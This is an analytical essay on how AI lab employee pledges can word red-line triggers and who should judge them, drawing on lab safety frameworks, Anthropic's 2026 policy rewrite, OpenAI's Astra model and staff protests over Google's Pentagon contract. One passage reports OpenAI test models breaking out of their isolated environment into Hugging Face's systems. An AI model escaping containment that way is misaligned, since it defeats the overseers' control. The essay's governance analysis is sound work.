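# Specifying and adjudicating red-line triggers in AI lab employee pledges

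## What a pledge trigger is and what it has to do

An employee pledge is a promise by people who work at an artificial intelligence (AI) company, or lab, to take a stated action together if a stated condition is met. For example, they might promise to stop work if the lab releases a powerful model without the protections it had announced. The trigger is the event that makes the action due, and the adjudicator is the person or body that decides whether that event has happened. Few people have written about such triggers directly, so most of the evidence comes from comparable cases, such as labs' published safety policies, past ultimatums by staff, and contract disputes.

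Suppose a researcher who worries about where AI is heading joins a lab because of its safety commitments. She knows that employers drift from their commitments, so she writes down a red line saying she'll leave if the lab starts racing toward artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do). She tells her manager, who seems to take it seriously. Some months later, the lab changes the commitments. She can threaten to quit, but the lab has already changed course in public, and one resignation probably won't reverse that. She can promise to quit next time, but her manager now has less reason to believe her. She also may not have noticed when she wrote the red line that nobody had agreed on what counts as racing, so the lab can tell her that it isn't racing.

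Something close to this happened at Google DeepMind. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Alex Turner describes campaigning inside the company against a military contract and then resigning. In a second essay, *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, published under the name turntrout, Turner points out that DeepMind and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, pledged in 2018 not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Google signed the contract, and the people who had pledged stayed. Hassabis maintains that the company's principles haven't changed. Turner answers that Hassabis co-wrote the post that removed the weapons ban from Google's AI Principles.

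The 2018 promise covered the signers' own conduct but didn't specify what they would do if their employer acted contrary to it, or who would decide whether the employer had. It therefore wasn't an employee pledge as defined above, and these gaps made it easy for everyone to stay in their jobs.

### The parts of a pledge

In an invented example of a fuller pledge, employees promise that if their lab releases a model before finishing the safety tests it has published, they will all stop work the following Monday. The promise takes effect once 200 people have signed. A retired judge decides whether the lab finished the tests. Work resumes when the lab completes them, and the promise lapses after two years.

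Here the trigger is the release with unfinished tests, the action is stopping work, and the adjudicator is the judge. The exit condition, which ends the action, is completion of the tests, and the expiry is the two-year limit. The participation threshold is 200. It's easy to confuse with the trigger because both must be met before anyone acts, but the threshold protects a signatory (an employee who has made the pledge) from walking out alone, while the trigger ties the walkout to something the lab did.

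The pledged action can be much narrower than a walkout. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that organisers at DeepMind's London office, where 1,200 employees are about to vote on a union, want a right to refuse particular projects on ethical grounds. One of their concerns is technology that gives militaries an "unfettered" ability to automate killing. Even this right needs a trigger, because somebody has to decide which projects fit that description. The focus here is on the trigger and the adjudicator, and the other parts of a pledge matter only where they change what a trigger has to do.

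### A shared resignation agreement

In 2026 an AI safety researcher, probably Boyd Kane, a fellow of the MATS research programme, asked whether a union would help employees who can't do much alone by letting them bargain together. But US labour law requires employers to bargain over wages, hours and other terms and conditions of employment, and a decision to train a more dangerous model doesn't obviously fall under these. The law also excludes supervisors, which may rule out people who lead research teams. One reader objected that leading a team isn't enough to make someone a supervisor, since the legal test is whether they have authority to hire, fire, discipline or direct others using independent judgement.

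Striking is risky too. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *NLRB v. Mackay Radio*, an employer may permanently replace people who strike over economic demands, but must take back those who strike over its unfair labour practices. Many AI researchers hold visas that depend on their jobs, and many have much of their wealth in shares they forfeit if they leave early. The author became more hopeful about a real union after the labour lawyer Matt Bruenig disputed much of this pessimism.

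The alternative was a union-like agreement in which employees would pledge to resign if the lab crossed certain red lines. They would all sign the same text and let the lab see it. The shared text is the important part of the design because it lets managers weigh the prospect of many resignations before deciding whether to cross a line. Hundreds of slightly different private red lines would give them nothing definite to plan around.

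Whether the pledge works then depends on how its red lines are worded, and the author admitted being unsure what they would look like. A line has to mark a serious danger, because employees won't give up millions of dollars in shares over a model behaving badly in one test, and the lab knows this. But if the line marks only the gravest dangers, the resignations may come too late to change anything. Employees also disagree about which dangers are real, so it is hard to write a text that many of them will sign.

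A third party could hold the signatures and tell the lab how many people have signed, but not who they are. An encrypted scheme might do part of this with less need for trust. It would be modeled on Callisto, a system for reporting sexual assault that alerts a lawyer only once enough people have named the same person. The third party could also rule on whether the lab has crossed a line, but the author suspected that this only moves the problem to someone else. That is true of vague wording, since an outsider knows no better than an insider what "racing" means. But an outsider has less to lose from the answer, which is some advantage.

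The agreement might be useful even if nobody ever resigned. A lab with many signatories could point to them as a sign that its staff care enough about safety to make real sacrifices for it, and a lab that advertises its caution but has no signatories would look worse. The author suggested that non-profits stand ready to hire staff on visas who resign, because the annual cap on H-1B work visas doesn't apply to non-profit research organisations. The jobs would have to be genuine, and a small organisation might suddenly have to provide dozens of them.

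The author expected a lab that didn't care about safety to study the red lines and look for ways to carry on without technically crossing any. Choosing resignation as the pledged action is a further weakness. When a reader asked what else employees could do, Kane replied that resigning removes a person's bargaining power with the employer, which makes it "a nuclear bomb sort of strategy". Signatories can use the threat only once, so they have a strong reason to get the trigger right.

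### Safety frameworks and if-then commitments

A lab's own safety framework is an obvious place to look for ready-made red lines. A safety framework is a published policy that sets out which model abilities require which protections. Twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had one by December 2025, according to the survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a group that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities.

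Nine of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the policy calls for a halt or for stronger protections, called safeguards. A common threshold is the ability to help a person with little training make a biological weapon. Some safeguards limit what users can get out of a model, for instance by training it to refuse dangerous requests or by monitoring for misuse. Others guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who has the weights can run a copy and undo the refusal training.

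Most of these policies rest on if-then commitments. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes these as promises that if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay its work if they aren't ready. The primer's main example is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may offer such a model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get that advice, and it must store the weights where terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't do both shouldn't deploy the model, or even keep it.

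An employee pledge can use this form and add a second promise. The lab promises safeguards if a model reaches the capability, and the employees promise to stop work if the model reaches it and the safeguards aren't there.

A lab can rewrite its own framework, and METR found that all twelve policies include provisions for updates. So the lab in the opening case may not have broken a promise when it changed its commitments, and a pledge that refers to "the framework" needs to specify which version.

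It's also hard to know whether a model has reached a threshold. The ideal experiment would give novices the model and see whether they could build and release a weapon, but nobody can responsibly run it. Developers mostly use easier substitutes, such as questions about biology and chemistry. As the Carnegie Endowment primer explains, a poor score on an easy test is decent evidence that the model can't do the hard task, but a good score is much weaker evidence that it can. Tests can also understate a model's ability if the testers prompt it badly or give it too few tools, and overstate it if the model has memorised similar problems. Some developers therefore leave a buffer, so that the "then" part applies when tests suggest that the capability is near.

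### False triggers and missed triggers

A false trigger occurs when the pledge takes effect although the lab did nothing the signatories feared. A missed trigger occurs when the lab does what they feared and the pledge doesn't take effect. Suppose the trigger is the release of a model above a capability threshold without the matching safeguards. Signatories will walk out over a harmless release if the tests overstate the model's ability, and will keep working after a dangerous one if the tests understate it.

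If a pledge is triggered falsely, signatories lose their pay and perhaps their careers, and the lab loses work it had every right to do. The employees also can't use the same threat again. The harm from a missed trigger is less visible. Employees may have stayed at the lab, or kept their worries to themselves, because they trusted the pledge to take effect when it mattered.

Wording that makes false triggers rarer tends to make missed triggers more common, and vice versa, so signatories need some idea of how bad each would be. Let *p* be the probability, given what they know, that the lab has done what they feared. Let *F* be how bad it would be to act when it hasn't, and *M* how bad it would be not to act when it has. Acting is better in expectation when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). Someone who thinks a missed trigger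 is nine times as bad as a false one should want to act at any probability above 10%, while someone who thinks they are equally bad should wait until it passes 50%. Colleagues with thresholds this different may be asked to sign the same text.

### Four tests for a trigger

A trigger has to be observable, decidable, hard to design around, and early enough to matter.

A trigger is observable if signatories, or someone they trust to tell them, can find out that the event has happened. A public model release is easy to observe, but few people can see a manager cut a safety test short, and most signatories will be working on other teams at the time.

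A trigger is decidable if people who agree on the facts would also agree on whether it has fired. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior OpenAI employee, had resigned over the company's agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI said the agreement made its red lines clear: "no domestic surveillance and no autonomous weapons." Nobody disputed that OpenAI had signed the agreement, but that didn't settle whether its terms kept to those lines.

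A short, forceful red line can unite people without making clear when someone has crossed it. The investor who writes as mhdempsey noticed the same problem in *AI Safety Has 12 Months Left*, after staff from several labs had signed a solidarity letter during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The moral issue was about as close to yes-or-no as such issues get, but whether the red lines had survived was still debatable afterwards.

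Designing around a trigger means doing what it was meant to prevent without meeting its literal terms. For example, if the trigger is a public release, a lab can use the model internally for months without releasing it.

Turner's campaign failed on timing. Hassabis told Turner to send the proposal to two senior policy staff, and by Turner's account it sat with them until Google had signed. A trigger tied to the signing would have been perfectly observable but too late to prevent the deal. A pledge may also weaken over time. In *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, the journalist Garrison Lovely argues that AI workers lose leverage as AI automates their work. If so, a walkout that would hurt a lab now might barely slow it in a few years.

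Passing all four tests at once is difficult. Releases and signed contracts are easy to see, but by then the lab has usually done what the pledge opposes. Decisions early in a project leave more time to object, but fewer people witness them. The researcher's line about racing toward AGI might have come early enough, and she could have watched the hiring and the spending. But she and her manager could have looked at the same figures and never agreed on whether they amounted to a race.

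There are four main views about what to write instead. One is to tie the trigger to the lab's own safety framework, so that the pledge takes effect when the lab breaks or weakens its published commitments. Another is to list specific events that anyone can check, such as a release without a published safety report. A third is to state a general standard, such as "reckless" development, and rely on someone to judge later whether it applies. The last is to set no conduct trigger in advance and have people act once enough of them have signed, as a headcount-only pledge of May 2026 does.

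## First view: tie the trigger to the lab's own safety framework

On this view, employees shouldn't write red lines of their own but should hold the lab to the ones in its safety framework.

The main attraction of this view is that managers would find it much harder to dismiss a red line the lab itself drafted and published than one written by employees, which they could call naive or say would make normal work impossible. Using the lab's text also helps colleagues with different concerns agree on a trigger. Someone who worries about biological weapons and someone who worries about AI escaping human control may never agree on a list of dangers, but both can agree that the lab should do what it said it would do.

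A framework also comes with people who apply it, so signatories don't have to run their own tests. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and recommends safeguards, and employees can ask for a summary. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, that a Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance at Anthropic and that staff can report suspected violations anonymously. These arrangements aren't permanent. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team behind its framework in July 2026, though OpenAI disputes this (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026).

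Some evidence suggests that frameworks change what labs do. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI slowed development of a model called Astra until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy, believes the old version made the company's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons.

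### The wording at three labs

The second version of OpenAI's framework, dated 15 April 2025, covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by giving novices real help in making a known biological weapon. It reaches Critical if it creates a new kind of danger, such as by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without human guidance.

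A High model needs safeguards before release. At Critical, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls" that would meet a Critical standard. Taken literally, the halt ends once OpenAI has written down which safeguards would be good enough, though another passage requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development. An employee who remembers only the word "halt" will expect a longer stop than OpenAI promised.

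Anthropic's promise was broader. Until February 2026, it described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public promise not to "train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that would keep the risks acceptable. Williams and Freund read this as implying that Anthropic would pause whenever it lacked those measures.

Google DeepMind's nearest equivalent is its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets "critical capability levels" for dangerous abilities. Under the 2025 text, a model that reaches one of these levels goes on general release only after a company governance body approves its safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. This gives employees a definite requirement to cite at release, but much less to cite during training.

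### Two sample triggers

Signatories could turn wording like this into a trigger with very little drafting. One sample deals with a lab that breaks its framework:

> We will stop work if the lab keeps training a model that has reached a threshold in its current safety framework without the safeguards the framework requires at that threshold.

This can't catch a breach of a rule that no longer exists, so another sample deals with a lab that gets rid of the rules:

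> We will stop work if the lab abandons its safety framework.

A lab would find it awkward to object publicly to either sample. The best test of them is Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its safety framework. The rewrite doesn't show how a pledge performs, but we can ask how each sample would have applied to it.

### Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then commitments, in September 2023. It called the policy's levels of protection AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if a model was going to reach the next level of ability before the matching protections were ready. Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, no longer contains that promise.

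Anthropic cut other commitments as well. The old policy set out protections for two levels beyond the abilities of current models, and the new one covers only the next level. Anthropic had also committed to security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model's weights. It now recommends that level of security for the whole industry, and says it will "strive to advance" the recommendation but doesn't promise to follow it alone.

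Version 3.0 also moved the threshold for AI research. Under the old policy, the next threshold was a model that could do the whole job of an entry-level, remote-only Anthropic researcher. Once a model reached it, the company had to produce an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. A higher threshold covered models that dramatically accelerate AI progress. Version 3.0 has a single threshold, a model that can compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one year, which is how Anthropic had previously measured the higher threshold. Anthropic no longer commits to the affirmative case, though it recommends that the industry produce a "strong argument" at the new threshold.

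In return, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report assesses the overall risk from its models, including those used internally if Anthropic thinks they add significant risk, and explains why the company decided to go ahead. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety goals, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments. The company also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's protections where they are more effective and cost about the same. It kept every protection it already had, including its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, which it will maintain whatever its competitors do.

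The old promise had never been absolute. In the first version, a footnote let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version made this exception much wider. Anthropic might lower its protections if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent measures. Anthropic would then press the US government to regulate.

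Anthropic's main argument for the rewrite was that if one lab slows down alone, less careful developers take the lead. Karnofsky also saw no plausible way to reach the next level of protection, which would have to withstand state-backed attacks, in time without pausing, perhaps for years. He didn't expect a pause to alert others to the danger, because he thought there would be a long period in which Anthropic could no longer show that its models were safe but couldn't convince anyone else that they were dangerous.

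Karnofsky's other reason matters more for pledges. Under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed the next threshold could have been extremely damaging to the company, so there was enormous pressure to find that it hadn't. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls, but he had felt the pressure.

Williams and Freund were rather negative at first, mostly because they thought dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying the changes. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep a promise the company wouldn't follow. The new reports also gave outsiders more information, although Anthropic still mostly assesses its own work. Their remaining worry was that other companies would cite Anthropic to justify weakening their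 own promises, without adding the new reporting.

Others were angrier and complained that Anthropic had let everyone believe the policy was binding. Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for that impression. An employee who took a job because of the policy would have a particular reason to feel misled. But people also disagree about how strong the pause commitment had ever been, so an adjudicator would have had to decide whether Anthropic had made the commitment at all before ruling on whether the company broke it.

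I think this damages the first view's main argument, because the lab wrote the commitments and still called them unreasonable. Anthropic held that some of its commitments made sense only if other companies matched them.

### What the samples would have done that day

The training trigger refers to the lab's current framework, so it changes whenever the lab edits the framework. The move to version 3.0 on 24 February would not have set it off, and it would have covered less from then on. Suppose Anthropic later trains a model that can do an entry-level researcher's job, and writes no affirmative case. That would have breached the old policy, and signatories would have stopped work. It doesn't breach version 3.0, because the model hasn't reached any of that version's AI research thresholds.

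If the same trigger had named version 2.2, the last one before the rewrite, it would have stayed in force. It probably wouldn't have fired on the day of the rewrite, because Anthropic hadn't removed any protection already in place, but it would still have applied to the researcher-level model later.

The abandonment trigger isn't decidable, because people who agreed on the facts would still have argued about whether Anthropic had abandoned its framework. The company still had a document called the Responsible Scaling Policy, an officer in charge of it, and more reporting than before, so a manager could reasonably say that the framework had improved. A signatory could reasonably answer that a framework without the pause isn't the one she signed up to defend.

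More exact wording helps a little. The pledge could quote the sentence about not training or deploying dangerous models, and fire if Anthropic deletes it. Anyone can check whether a sentence is still in a public document. But then the pledge also fires if Anthropic replaces the sentence with a stricter one, and if the pledge makes an exception for replacements that are "at least as strict", someone would have to judge strictness.

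### OpenAI's rules in December 2026

Anthropic replaced one text with another on a known date. OpenAI has kept its old framework and added new documents, so its current rules are harder to identify.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it needed to go beyond its existing framework and would revise it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the rewrite as already under way. By then OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run, but some work on Astra continued under tighter security.

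OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, designated Astra as the company's first Critical model. In the same post, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release and said that it had restarted the large training run on 28 August. The training trigger would have been hard to apply to this sequence. While OpenAI was still unsure about Astra, it could say that the model hadn't been shown to reach the threshold, and when it announced that Astra had reached it, it also announced that the safeguards were sufficient. An adjudicator would have to decide whether those judgements were right, but the trigger's wording should at least cover a model that the lab "cannot rule out" is past a threshold.

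OpenAI said in its 2025 framework (Version 2) that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. Version 2 appears to have still been in place when Astra reached that level, and it appears to be the latest published version as of December 2026. OpenAI broke no promise, because it had stated only an expectation. Signatories who want to hold a lab to a statement like that would have to make it a condition in their own pledge.

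The newer rules are outside the safety framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September) says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and was still writing a framework to codify the practice.

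OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November. It divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, and OpenAI may stop training or hold back a release if the evidence is insufficient, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). A pledge that names only the Preparedness Framework would not cover these reviews, although a skipped review might be a better trigger than a disputed threshold.

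A trigger tied to the lab's framework would also have missed the event that prompted much of this discussion. In July, OpenAI models under test broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not designated any model as Critical at that point, so the promise to halt didn't apply. The trigger would not have been met, even if signatories had pledged because they feared this kind of loss of control.

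Laws that require labs to publish their safety rules help less than one might expect, because a lab can probably weaken its more ambitious policy without changing the one it publishes to satisfy the law. OpenAI wrote a separate document for California and EU law, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which mostly covers models it has already deployed externally. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, with practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document.

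### Pinning a dated version

The obvious repair is to pin the pledge to a dated version and attach a copy:

> We will stop work if a model has reached a threshold in the attached version of the lab's safety framework, or the lab cannot rule out that it has, and the lab keeps training it without the safeguards that version requires. The attached version applies even if the lab has since changed its framework.

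This stops the lab from editing the pledge, but it also gives up some of what made the framework attractive. Once Anthropic drops the entry-level researcher threshold, its staff have no duty to test for it or tell anyone the result. The signatories are then enforcing an old document that nobody at the lab applies, and they need their own adjudicator.

Old versions have gaps as well. Anthropic's earlier policy referred to ASL-4 standards for more dangerous models, but the company never clearly defined them. A pledge tied to that version would hold Anthropic to a standard with little content. Signatories could define the standards themselves, but then they could no longer tell the lab that the words were its own.

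Pinning the pledge to one version of a framework also brings in that version's escape clauses. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework allows the company to lower its protections if a competitor passes a threshold without equivalent ones. Under a similar clause in OpenAI's 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It must say publicly that it is doing so, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. Signatories need to decide in advance whether they accept such clauses. Removing them makes the pledge stricter than anything the lab promised, but if they stay, one careless competitor could stop the pledge from applying.

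### Treating a weaker framework as a trigger

A pledge tied to a fixed version of the lab's framework still isn't triggered when the lab rewrites the framework. Some signatories will want to act at that point, before a dangerous model exists, and could make any weakening of the framework a trigger.

A trigger that fires on any change to the framework would fire far too often. In version 2 of its framework, released in April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk, moved nuclear and radiological dangers to a list for further research, and made AI self-improvement a tracked category of its own. Some of these changes weaken the framework and others strengthen it, and few employees would resign over the change on persuasion. OpenAI also called the framework a "living document" that it expected to keep updating. If a pledge covered every update, employees would soon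 either ignore it or have already resigned over a minor one.

The more serious objection is that such a trigger discourages honesty. A lab that no longer intends to keep a promise can say so, as Anthropic did, or it can leave the promise in place and find reasons why it doesn't apply. If only the first choice leads to a walkout, the second becomes more attractive. A pledge would also add to the pressure that Karnofsky described. The people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold would know that saying yes could set off a mass walkout, and some of them might have signed the pledge themselves. A lab that is still writing its framework would also have a reason to promise less.

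This is a good objection, but it doesn't show that labs should be able to revise their commitments without consequence. Employees who accepted a job or stayed in one because of a promise lose something when the lab withdraws it, however frankly the lab explains why. Williams and Freund themselves suggest that the old pause commitment was useful partly because breaking it would have been embarrassing. If a lab can avoid that embarrassment by publishing a new version first, the commitment never constrained the lab much.

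The argument about competitors is harder to answer from inside one company. If Anthropic is right that a lab that slows down alone just hands the lead to others, a pledge at Anthropic alone has the same defect. Pledges at several labs, tied to the same thresholds, would partly avoid this problem. The labs' frameworks currently use different thresholds, but on 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed shared ones, at which every developer would have to show adequate safeguards before going further. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal doesn't specify the first threshold or the evidence a lab would need to pass it, so a pledge can't yet quote either.

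In the meantime, a narrower trigger could separate most honest revisions from convenient ones by their timing. It would fire only if the lab removes or lowers a required safeguard while it has a model that has reached the relevant threshold, or while it cannot rule out that it has one. Anthropic's removal of its future security commitments probably wouldn't have counted, because it came before the company had declared any model to be at the levels they covered. OpenAI already had a model that might be Critical when it announced its rewrite, so loosening the cybersecurity rules then would have counted. The changes OpenAI has described since then mostly add requirements, which wouldn't count.

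This version lets a lab change its rules early, but it would also miss a lab that weakens them a year before it needs to. Signatories who also tie their pledge to the old version of the framework would still have a trigger when the dangerous model arrives, provided someone is still testing for the old threshold.

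## Second view: list specific events that anyone can check

On this view, signatories should write a short list of acts that can be named and dated, and promise to stop work if the lab does any of them. People can find out whether a lab signed a contract on a given day without interpreting a safety framework.

A list of specific events avoids the main problem with borrowing the lab's text, which is that the lab can change a trigger by editing that text. When Anthropic rewrote its policy, any trigger that referred to the current policy changed too. Events also take less judgment to apply. Colleagues who disagree about how dangerous a model is can still agree on whether it came out before its risk report, and an adjudicator would only have to compare two dates. Managers know exactly what would set off a walkout, so the threat is more likely to work without anyone having to carry it out.

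Staff already act on such events without a pledge. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that research engineer Sofia Liguori left Google DeepMind over the company's current military contracts rather than speculative fears of an AI apocalypse.

### Three sample events

The first sample deals with military sales:

> We will stop work if the lab signs a contract that gives a military access to its models and does not include the attached clause on autonomous weapons.

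Anyone who can see the contract can compare it with the attached clause. But the trigger doesn't cover sales through a contractor, sales to police or immigration agencies, or customers who sign the clause and then ignore it.

A sample about releases is even simpler:

> We will stop work if the lab releases a model before publishing its risk report.

This leaves out models the lab uses only internally. Any report would also satisfy it, even two vague pages posted an hour before the release. Signatories could list what the report must contain, but someone would then have to judge whether the contents were good enough.

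The last sample protects the people who do the checking:

> We will stop work if the lab dissolves its safety review board.

A lab can weaken a board without dissolving it, by cutting its budget, leaving seats empty or sending it fewer cases. Even a closure can be disputed, as when OpenAI contested the report that it had disbanded its preparedness team.

A list leaves out any event that its writers didn't think of. Few people would have written down "our models break into Hugging Face during a test" before July 2026. A longer list would cover more events, but all the signatories must be willing to stop work over each one added.

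### The 2018 weapons pledge

The best-known promise of this general kind is the *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technology. Signers promised that they would "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, sale or use of lethal autonomous weapons. When the institute announced the pledge in Stockholm that July, more than 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed, including Google DeepMind and Demis Hassabis. HR Career's *Tech heads sign robo-pledge* also lists Jeff Dean, who then led research at Google's AI division.

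The pledge covers four activities and one type of weapon, which it describes as "selecting and engaging targets without human intervention", but the word "support" is ambiguous. An engineer who designs the targeting software for such a weapon clearly supports it, but it's much less clear whether an engineer does so by improving a general-purpose model that an army later buys. The pledge has no trigger and no adjudicator, so signers have to decide for themselves.

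Even on a generous reading, a red line at fully autonomous weapons leaves out a lot of military AI. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that such a line sets "a remarkably low bar", because companies are already building tools that help soldiers identify and rank targets. If a person approves each strike, the weapon isn't acting without human intervention, however little time that person had to think.

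### Turner's campaign and Dean's pledge

In 2026, Alex Turner tried to use the 2018 pledge as a trigger. The campaign began that January as an attempt to stop Google from selling cloud services to immigration agencies, after federal officers had killed at least two people. It grew when the Pentagon began pressing AI companies to accept "all lawful use" of their models, meaning that the companies would add no restrictions beyond the law.

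Turner doubted that Google would care if 100 ordinary engineers quit. He thought a few people who were very hard to replace might matter more. Dean, by then Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of its Gemini models, might be enough alone. Turner also argued that a larger group would be easier to break up, because the company could offer the senior members $15 million each to stay and the rest would lose confidence in one another.

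Dean seemed sympathetic. He had publicly criticised mass surveillance, and at Turner's request he signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. Turner reasoned that Dean had, in a sense, already agreed to quit if Google accepted an "all lawful use" deal, because staying would mean supporting autonomous weapons. The two had lunch in March. Turner proposed that Dean lead a new body to review military contracts, but Dean didn't take up the idea.

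Google signed the deal in late April, despite staff letters urging it to refuse. Dean stayed, but Turner left on 9 June. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, confirms the deal and reports that Turner gave it as the reason for resigning.

Dean left too on 5 August, about a hundred days after the deal. Fortune (2026) reported that he was co-founding Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Dean said that working outside a public company would leave room for decisions that weren't purely in its financial interest. Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* explains only that he wanted to try something new, and adds that Google is an investor in the new company. Turner updated the longer essay to say that Dean had honoured his pledge, but acknowledged that no public information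 connects his departure to the contract.

Most of what passed between Dean and Google's leaders isn't public. Turner doesn't describe the lunch in detail and is only guessing that Dean never threatened to leave, because the contract would probably contain at least some binding restrictions if he had. This is weak evidence, since Google could have heard the threat and signed anyway. In *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that Dean didn't use his full leverage, but says that Dean went further than almost anyone else and shouldn't be blamed before people who did nothing.

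### What the pledge required

On Turner's reading, a signer can't keep building a model for a military that wants autonomous weapons once the company has given up its power to restrict them. One could object that failing to prohibit a use isn't the same as supporting it. Turner answers that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility", because Google chose terms under which it wouldn't find out how its model was used.

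On a narrower reading, the pledge covers only a signer's own work, so Dean could have stayed as long as he refused weapons projects. There is some evidence that Google was making a similar distinction. The Next Web reports that in February the company dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, although it officially blamed a lack of resources. But the narrow reading fits Dean less well than it would fit most employees, because he helped lead the model that Google was supplying.

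A signer might also say the pledge applies only once somebody uses the model in an autonomous weapon. That is a reasonable interpretation of "support", but it makes the pledge nearly useless for classified work, where the signer will probably never learn about the use.

Turner's reading has the most force as a moral argument. As an interpretation of the text it is only one of several, and even Turner allows that an honest signer could explain why staying is consistent with the pledge. A version that left less room for argument might have been:

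> I will resign within 30 days if Google signs a contract that lets a military use its models for any lawful purpose.

Under this wording, Dean would have had to leave by the end of May or admit that he had broken his promise. He might also have declined to sign. Thousands of people could sign the 2018 text partly because it didn't specify what they would have to give up.

### "Should not" in the Google contract

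The full contract is classified, and the public wording comes from a report by The Information, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*. Outsiders can therefore judge the contract only from a few reported passages.

One passage in Google's Pentagon contract covers autonomous weapons and mass surveillance inside the United States. The parties agree that the AI isn't meant for either purpose and "should not be used" for them without "appropriate human oversight and control". Another passage gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions. Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* quotes Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, who points out that "should not", unlike "shall not" or "will not", places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Bullock also thinks the contract obliges Google to remove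 technical safeguards that interfere with a lawful use.

The word "appropriate" is also a problem. According to the Australian Army site The Cove, US policy already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and British policy has a similar phrase. The Pentagon could probably satisfy Google's clause by following its existing rules and deciding for itself what is appropriate.

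In Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), a Google spokesperson presents nearly the same words as a continuing commitment. A trigger that fired on "a contract with no clause about autonomous weapons" would have missed the deal, because Google could point to a clause. The sample trigger above would have caught the deal only if the clause attached to it used binding words and the trigger required those exact words. Event lists need this much care even when the event is as simple as signing a contract.

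### Turner's framework as a piece of drafting

Turner had offered Google an alternative, a 25-page proposal that Hassabis passed to his policy staff. Turner's general version of it, *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* (2026), contains two red lines, which Turner calls Standards, and a procedure for applying them.

Standard 1 forbids using the company's AI in any system that selects and attacks targets, unless "appropriate human control is exercised over each specific engagement decision". Google's contract also uses the word "appropriate", but Turner explains it. An identifiable person must form an independent judgement about each attack, taking into account the target and the risk to civilians. A system fails the standard if it produces recommendations too quickly for anyone to evaluate, even if a person nominally approves each one. This would cover some of the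 targeting tools that the 2018 pledge leaves out.

Standard 2 forbids using bulk data to produce profiles or risk scores of people who aren't already individually under investigation. It covers data that an agency bought, which closes a common loophole. For anyone in the United States, a judge must also approve the analysis.

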